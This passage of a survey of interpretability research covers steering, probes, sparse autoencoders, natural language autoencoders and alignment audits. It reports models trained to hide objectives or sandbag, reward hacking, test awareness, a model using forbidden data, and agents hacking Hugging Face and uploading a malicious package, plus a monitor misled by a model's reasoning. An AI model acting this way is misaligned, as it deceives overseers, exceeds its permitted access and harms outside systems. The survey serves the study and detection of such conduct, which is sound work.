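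$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}.$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. If any of the three ratings is zero, so is the overall score, so a model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, chose the best on half the instructions and reported results on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
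|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
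| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, and its lead grew with model size. It scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference vectors scored about 0.24 on both. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented for the comparison, came closest to prompting among the methods that add a vector to activations.

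Detection was much easier. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, did almost as well as the best probe. Wu and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on word patterns in the machine-written texts, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that a method has found anything interesting in the activations.

The linear probe was among the best detectors but also among the worst steering methods. A direction can separate two groups of texts very well even if adding it to the activations has little useful effect. Similarly, choosing SAE features with labelled texts fixed most of their weakness in detection but didn't improve steering at all.

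### A partial rebuttal

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced those labels using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. They measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post and looked for features whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball". They then dropped rare tags, along with features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

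These features steered Gemma 2 9B far better than the ones in AxBench. On several forums they matched the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, although prompting still scored higher. A random sample of features with the old labels did about as badly as before, which suggests that the improvement came from the selection and labelling.

The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, however. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used the old concept labels. Prompting did better with the new tags, probably because they are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. They also started from the SAE features and kept the ones that best matched a tag, whereas an engineer usually starts from a concept, for which the SAE may not have a good feature.

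The rebuttal shows that some SAE features steer well, but it gives engineers little reason to use them. Jørgensen and Hansen largely agree. They call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and say it is less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

A steering vector can still be useful when it targets a specific fault. In 2026, users asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, and mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck in loops. Astra confirmed this from the model's answers, wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, built a direction from them and changed the model's MLP weights accordingly. Its performance improved significantly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is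 equivalent to ordinary steering with a strength that depends on the current activations, although many people had taken it as a sign that AI could now program other networks' weights directly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the edit further by training the part that sets the strength.

### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

AxBench tests whether a text is about a topic. In a March 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked at a harder property, whether a user intends harm. They expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary probe can use every entry of the activations, including entries that match the labels only by coincidence in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each standing for a clear concept, should be less likely to pick up such coincidences, and so should work better on unfamiliar data.

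Both kinds of probe were trained on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a character. Other prompts made a harmless request about harmful text, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and harmless requests, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

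The ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, and it did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

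Part of the reason is that an SAE copies activations imperfectly. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the copies instead of the originals, and its performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The copies had evidently lost some information about harmful intent.

SAEs did help to expose unintended differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe probably scored better on unfamiliar data than it would have without the SAEs.

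Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could uncover misleading patterns in training data about as well. They also found that adding SAE probes to a combination of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement across many tasks. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

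According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes can still do better when many of the labels are wrong, and perhaps when there are few examples. They also cite research at Anthropic in which SAE features slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting misuse of biology, because a classifier could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. They suspect that a probe that could weigh different parts of the prompt would do as well.

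In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's work, Neel Nanda says that SAEs work less well than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. He says SAEs are good for finding possible explanations when nobody knows why a model is behaving oddly.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputes that the probing experiment tested SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. Marks thinks the experiment was worth doing, but that its result is evidence against interpretability in general, on a task where there was little reason to expect interpretability to help. Nanda replied that safety researchers care about detecting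 harmful intent, and that it would have been acceptable for the SAEs to do slightly worse. He takes the size of the gap as a sign that either the SAEs failed to find the right concept or harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model.

### Monitors that watch activations

Linear probes performed strongly in the same experiment. They also need very little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations they use. A probe on one layer adds a few thousand multiplications per token, while a second language model needs billions to read the same text. Both Anthropic and Google now use probes in the systems that guard their public models against misuse.

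A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC may still not be enough by itself. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many users, but checking them all with a slower, more accurate classifier would take little compute, since it would read only about one request in a thousand.

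Probes can also monitor for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by taking a shortcut, such as finding the answer key or tampering with the tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts. These figures include milder behaviour, such as copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem.

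Goodfire built a difference vector from simple artificial examples of code, then searched internet text for the passages that scored highest on it. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-conversion program that had cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither passage is a coding task, so the vector seems to respond to gaming a measure in general.

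According to Goodfire, probes based on this signal caught cases that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning, and they worked on data quite unlike the training examples. Engineers could use them to stop a training run while a model is cheating, or to find and fix tasks that can't be solved honestly. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests of the probes would be valuable. The title also claims more than the internet passages establish. They show what the signal responds to, which makes it a well-checked correlate, but they don't show that the model uses the signal when deciding to cheat.

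Probes may matter more as models write down less of their reasoning, because they could still read the activations when a text-only monitor has less text to read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

### Single neurons

Probes and difference vectors need labelled examples, and SAEs need compute-intensive training. Individual MLP neurons need neither, and Shone and Dunlap tried using them as detectors and steering vectors.

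Neuron $i$ adds $a_i(h)\, w_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i(h)$ is its activation and $w_i$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights. The activation can therefore serve as a detector and $w_i$ as a steering vector. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages on which each neuron was most active, automatic descriptions of those passages, and the words that $w_i$ promotes.

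The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. A trained probe is therefore usually still the better choice for detection when labels are available, and neurons are most useful when there are none.

These results are surprising because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the companion post, Shone and Dunlap argue that a neuron is easier to understand from what it adds to the residual stream than from what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or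 less. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for training SAEs.

Choosing a neuron this way takes more mechanistic knowledge than building a difference vector, because it requires knowing what a particular part of the model contributes to the output, though not how the neuron works with others to produce a behaviour.

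### Do these successes count?

Orgad and colleagues include steering among the practical uses of interpretability, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. It was far from obvious that something as abstract as harmful intent would correspond to one direction in a model's activations, and even Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe worked. Without this discovery about how models represent information, few engineers would think of checking requests with a single dot product. Nanda adds that interpretability researchers are good at working with a model's internals, which can be valuable even when they aren't trying to explain anything. For example, a simple difference vector was useful in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

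Marks takes the opposite view and would count a probe as a baseline for interpretability methods to beat if people use it only as a classifier and don't examine the direction it found. The example with four requests supports this view, because building the detector took no knowledge of how the model works.

Although steering intervenes on the model, an engineer can't infer from its success that a vector represents the concept it was meant to. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and a larger multiple of that direction means more of the concept. But in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on its strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a task of their own, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt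 designed these vectors to behave strangely, and ordinary ones may fit the hypothesis better.

Probes and steering vectors are successes for the study of models' internals. On the four questions, though, deployed probes do well on adoption and on the comparison with other methods but poorly on depth, because they use only a correlate of the behaviour they detect.

Marks believes understanding is needed when nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might give the answer it has worked out to be correct, or the answer the person asking believes to be correct. If these answers match on every question the labellers can check, no set of labels will train a probe to tell the two behaviours apart, but someone who could read the model's features might be able to.

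Marks and colleagues tried this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They inspected the SAE features to find those related to gender, then removed them without using any gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than it had seemed, but still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common in practice, since engineers could create the missing examples with the effort they would otherwise spend on interpretability.

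## Finding and fixing unexpected unsafe behaviour

Marks's argument for interpretability depends on cases where engineers can't collect examples of the unwanted behaviour. This usually happens when a model does something harmful that nobody predicted, or may be doing so without anyone noticing. Engineers can't use a probe until they know what it should detect, so they must first diagnose the problem. Researchers call the search for a diagnosis an alignment audit. The baseline method is to talk to the model, read its written reasoning and search its training data.

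### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues tested whether audits work by planting a problem in a model and asking other researchers to find it. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 flaws in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models rate recipes higher if they include chocolate and rate answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

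Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found its hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. Access clearly mattered, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

Later experiments that replaced the human teams with AI agents help to separate the two. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won the game in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks up training documents by meaning, were both key to winning. But the agents succeeded only with an SAE whose own training data included the invented documents,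 and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) therefore suspect, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, that the SAE worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

SAEs did slightly better on an open copy of the model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built from Llama 3.3 70B for their *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Simple methods that only sampled the model's text revealed nothing about the objective. An SAE trained on ordinary chats did contain a feature that was active when the model exploited its flaws, even in habits with nothing obvious in common, such as recommending films and writing numbers with needless decimals. But the feature was also active for chemistry, and nobody tested whether it would have led an auditor to the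 objective.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviours than a single planted objective. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, or cheating on programming tests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

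| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus records from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

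The helper is another language model that produces many varied prompts, and it needs no access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best of these text-only tools on every type of model. On the easiest models to audit, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. SAEs made little difference overall.

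SAEs did help with some behaviours. On one model, conversation alone revealed a hidden scepticism about regulating AI in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, the investigator succeeded in 8, because features related to regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the text-only helpers succeeded in 15.

In other cases, the SAE gave a useful clue that the investigator didn't follow up. For a model that cheated at programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used the clue better. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigations, because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

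Text-only methods have limits too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which auditors without access to internals couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. Models that don't hide their behaviour are much easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and cleared two harmless ones.

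### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers don't deliberately plant faults in commercial models, so auditors have no known answers to check their findings against. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. It could therefore have behaved well because it was being tested, and auditors couldn't tell from the transcripts whether this was the case.

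Anthropic's researchers compared the model's SAE features at different stages of training. Features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, and they were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The researchers then steered against these features. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they also steered with difference vectors computed from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or as real. With this steering, the model less often mentioned being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

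Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a case where the model had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "do not use". Normally it left the data out. When researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model used the data, even as it wrote that this broke the rules. But none of the interventions made the model misbehave more than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did.

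These experiments show that the features can affect behaviour, but not how much they normally affect it. To find out, Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model, without steering, ten times on each of 100 prompts that tempt it to misbehave. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the strength of the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in misbehaviour and that the mechanism is still unknown. The features might, for instance, just make the model's ethical principles more prominent, without involving any strategy to fool testers.

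The audit led Anthropic to call for more realistic tests, because the model probably behaved somewhat better in obvious tests than it would elsewhere. It did not lead to a repair of the model. Researchers could have looked for the same problem without examining activations, by rewriting the scenarios and comparing the results. But if a model stops mentioning that it suspects a test, researchers can't tell from its text whether it no longer suspects one or has only stopped saying so.

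Anthropic has kept using the approach. Another of its system cards includes a section on suppressing test awareness. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effect on behaviour has been modest so far.

### Turning activations into sentences

The Sonnet 4.5 auditors could steer against test awareness because they already suspected it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is for cases where auditors don't know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two altered copies of the model under study, a verbaliser that turns activations into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into activations. Each round of training has four steps:

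1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers save one of its activation vectors, $h$.
2. The verbaliser receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover $h$.
4. The training procedure rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a good copy, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its copies better.

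With $V$ for the verbaliser and $R$ for the reconstructor, training minimises the average error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2.$$

Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) when the user seems to be Russian and (0, 1) when the user seems to be Spanish. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the squared error is 0.08 in both cases, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

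A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives a raw activation, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. The main training also made the descriptions better at revealing facts that the researchers knew the activations should contain, though the gain was sometimes small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification task.

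Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In the example above, the verbaliser could write "Spanish" for the Russian user and "Russian" for the Spanish one. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the FVE would still be 0.84.

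The initial training on summaries makes such a swap unlikely, because it ties words to their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the copies, so the verbaliser's choice of words probably doesn't contain a hidden code. But a swapped label would survive translation, so that test doesn't fully answer the objection.

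Interventions provide better evidence. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model switched about half the time to a rhyme that fitted the edit.

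Many details in the descriptions are false. An NLA that read a passage on Korean history got the general topic right but named a source that wasn't there. Claims are more reliable when they concern themes rather than details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

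More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in other models, descriptions became more useful but also contained more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that long training can even reduce performance on some auditing tasks. They reduced false claims by extending the method, including by letting the verbaliser use several layers and positions.

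### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In five such transcripts, the NLAs' descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it. One user had mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

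The auditors guessed that the cause was training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The model would have learned from such data to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The auditors later found data like this.

This is probably the best example of an NLA helping engineers, because its output suggested a cause they could remove. The understanding was fairly shallow, since the NLA described what the activations contained but not how the model computed its answer. It may also have been unnecessary, since engineers could have searched the training data for examples in which the prompt and answer were in different languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't compare the NLA with such a search, but they argue that nobody would have known to check for the user's native language with a more targeted tool.

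In another test, the auditors asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, confirmed that the model used its own earlier answer more than the tool's. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its final answer, so the auditors concluded that it had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. This analysis comes closer than most audit findings to describing the steps of a computation, and it helped the auditors decide how seriously to take the behaviour.

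The auditors also used NLAs to look for signs that the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when researchers steered the model towards test awareness and less common when they steered it away. But on the blackmail test, the NLAs detected awareness less often than the model expressed it openly, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. The NLA rates can show which tests seem more artificial to the model, but not how often the model recognises a test.

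### NLAs against other auditing tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the 2025 auditing game. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used different sets of tools to look for the objective behind the model's odd habits. When it couldn't search the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even with an SAE. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, so the NLA can't have worked as a search of its own training data, as the SAE may have.

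There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The NLA mentioned reward models only when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a relevant feature. At a later layer, it described individual habits but not their common cause. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the previous rules had undervalued.

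Searching the training data was a strong alternative to using an NLA. When the agent could search the documents used in the model's early training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, and an NLA added nothing. An NLA did help when the agent could search all the training data, because the agent tended to look in the wrong part.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) later collected unexpected behaviours that models had not been trained to show and tested explanations of them by editing the prompts. AI agents predicted whether each edit would change the model's behaviour, and agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result may be compatible with the one from the auditing game, because the model in that game had learned to hide its objective, whereas an ordinary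 transcript may already contain most of the useful clues.

The compute NLAs need also limits their use. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, and an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Engineers can use an NLA to study part of a suspicious transcript, but they can't run it on everything a model does. Monitoring everything with a probe takes far less compute.

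### Personas and sycophancy

Some research has tried to repair the model as well as diagnose the problem. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. To find the cause, OpenAI researchers compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, and found several that corresponded to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Steering towards it made a normal model misbehave, steering away from it made a misaligned model behave better, and its activity helped predict which models would be misaligned.

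This gave a causal explanation of where the problem lay and a possible way to detect it early. But the same researchers didn't need the feature to fix the model. They restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, also from 2025, used difference vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and making things up. In two small open models, the shift along a trait's vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with the change in the trait (0.76 to 0.97). Steering against a trait after fine-tuning weakened it but could also make the model less capable. Steering towards the trait during fine-tuning preserved more of the model's abilities. This works because the added vector supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise build into the weights, and engineers remove the vector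 afterwards.

The vectors can also identify training examples likely to cause such shifts. A simpler method is to have a language model read the data and flag bad examples, but the vectors caught some that it missed, so they are a useful addition. This kind of knowledge can also do harm, since people have weakened models' safeguards by using findings about how models refuse requests.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, flattering users and supporting bad ideas. The update had passed the company's tests, although some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users complained within days. OpenAI first adjusted the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version.

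OpenAI traced the problem to its training changes, in particular a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited sycophancy. The company found and fixed the fault without circuit analysis, and decided to add sycophancy to its pre-release checks. A persona vector might have given an earlier warning, but so might an ordinary test for sycophancy, which those checks had lacked.

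### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was an internal research prototype, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An independent investigation by METR, an AI research institute, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

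For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The agents had left a large written record, so the investigators could study how they worked together without inferring it from activations. OpenAI's response also relied on text and logs. It now watches agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

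Anthropic examined activations when it investigated incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning. In its first report, in July, Anthropic treated this as what the model believed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic says this claim was too strong.

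There was weak evidence from inside the model that it had hidden doubts. The model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these an NLA description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually come before a given word, found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of token positions in such passages and 8.2 per cent in comparable text. NLAs also described some of the model's answers to investigators as rationalisations, but Anthropic points out that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe what the model was writing.

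Experiments on the model's behaviour gave much clearer results. Investigators showed the model's tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at only 1 per cent of its actions. The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with changes to the text. Extra signs that the internet was real hardly affected what the model did, but an unambiguous statement that it was real stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 per cent of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when placed three turns earlier.

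Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than the results from its interpretability tools, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting what the model writes. But the written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, because it accepted the claim there that everything was simulated, and about 50 per cent without the reasoning.

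The investigation did not find a single root cause for the model's biased reading of the evidence. However, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning in a separate test, so it has a partial remedy even though it can't yet explain how the fault arises.

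## What researchers and laboratories conclude from the results

Researchers who have seen the same results disagree about whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer models, partly because they want different things from an explanation. An auditor would need a nearly complete account of how a model works to certify that it has no hidden aims. Anthropic's auditors needed far less to find out why a model sometimes answered in Russian.

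### The 99 per cent argument

In the 2023 debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued for a very high standard, and Neel Nanda was the field's main defender. Nanda agreed that the research was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability, but he and Greenblatt disagreed about how far it was from being useful.

Researchers can score an explanation by running it in place of the part it explains and measuring how much of the model's performance survives. Let $L_M$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_E$ the loss with the explanation in place, and $L_0$ the loss of a crude substitute, such as predicting each word from its overall frequency. Then

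$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_0 - L_E}{L_0 - L_M}.$$

Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating earlier words. The explanation of this head recovered 77 per cent of its effect, and a more exact account of the mechanism recovered 30 to 40 per cent. Greenblatt thought such scores were much too low, because even a weak model scores high on this scale. The losses below are invented to illustrate the problem.

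| Predictor | Loss | Share explained, starting from word frequencies | Share explained, starting from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 7.0 | 0% | – |
| GPT-2 | 3.0 | 80% | 0% |
| An explanation of GPT-4 | 2.5 | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

An explanation of GPT-4 that scores 90 per cent predicts text worse than GPT-3.5 does. It might cover grammar and common facts but leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessors. Greenblatt roughly estimated that any score below 98 per cent reduces GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, so an explanation needs to score about 99 per cent for researchers to be sure it includes what is new. Starting the scale at GPT-2, an idea raised in the debate, makes the shortfall easier to see but only rescales the same losses.

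Nanda called this a compelling point and had two replies. First, GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so researchers could study those cases directly instead of aiming for a high average. Second, the measurement is crude because replacing one part of a model disturbs the others, so some of the missing performance may not be due to flaws in the explanation. The second reply didn't convince the sceptics, since a bad score may simply mean that the explanation is wrong.

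The first reply is the better one, but it works only if researchers already know which cases matter. They don't know this when they certify a model as safe, and Nanda accepted that listing every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one would take a score of something like 99.9 per cent. The 99 per cent argument is weak for ordinary engineering. The StreamingLLM paper explained one consequence of the softmax formula, which would score close to zero as an account of a whole language model but was enough to identify which four tokens to keep.

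One participant proposed a test that would suit both sides. Researchers would take an explanation of something a large model does much better than a small one and build it into the small model. The explanation would pass if the small model then got 80 per cent of the way to the large one's performance. To pass, it would have to contain the ability itself, so a high score for grammar couldn't hide the ability's absence.

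### Complexity and the track record

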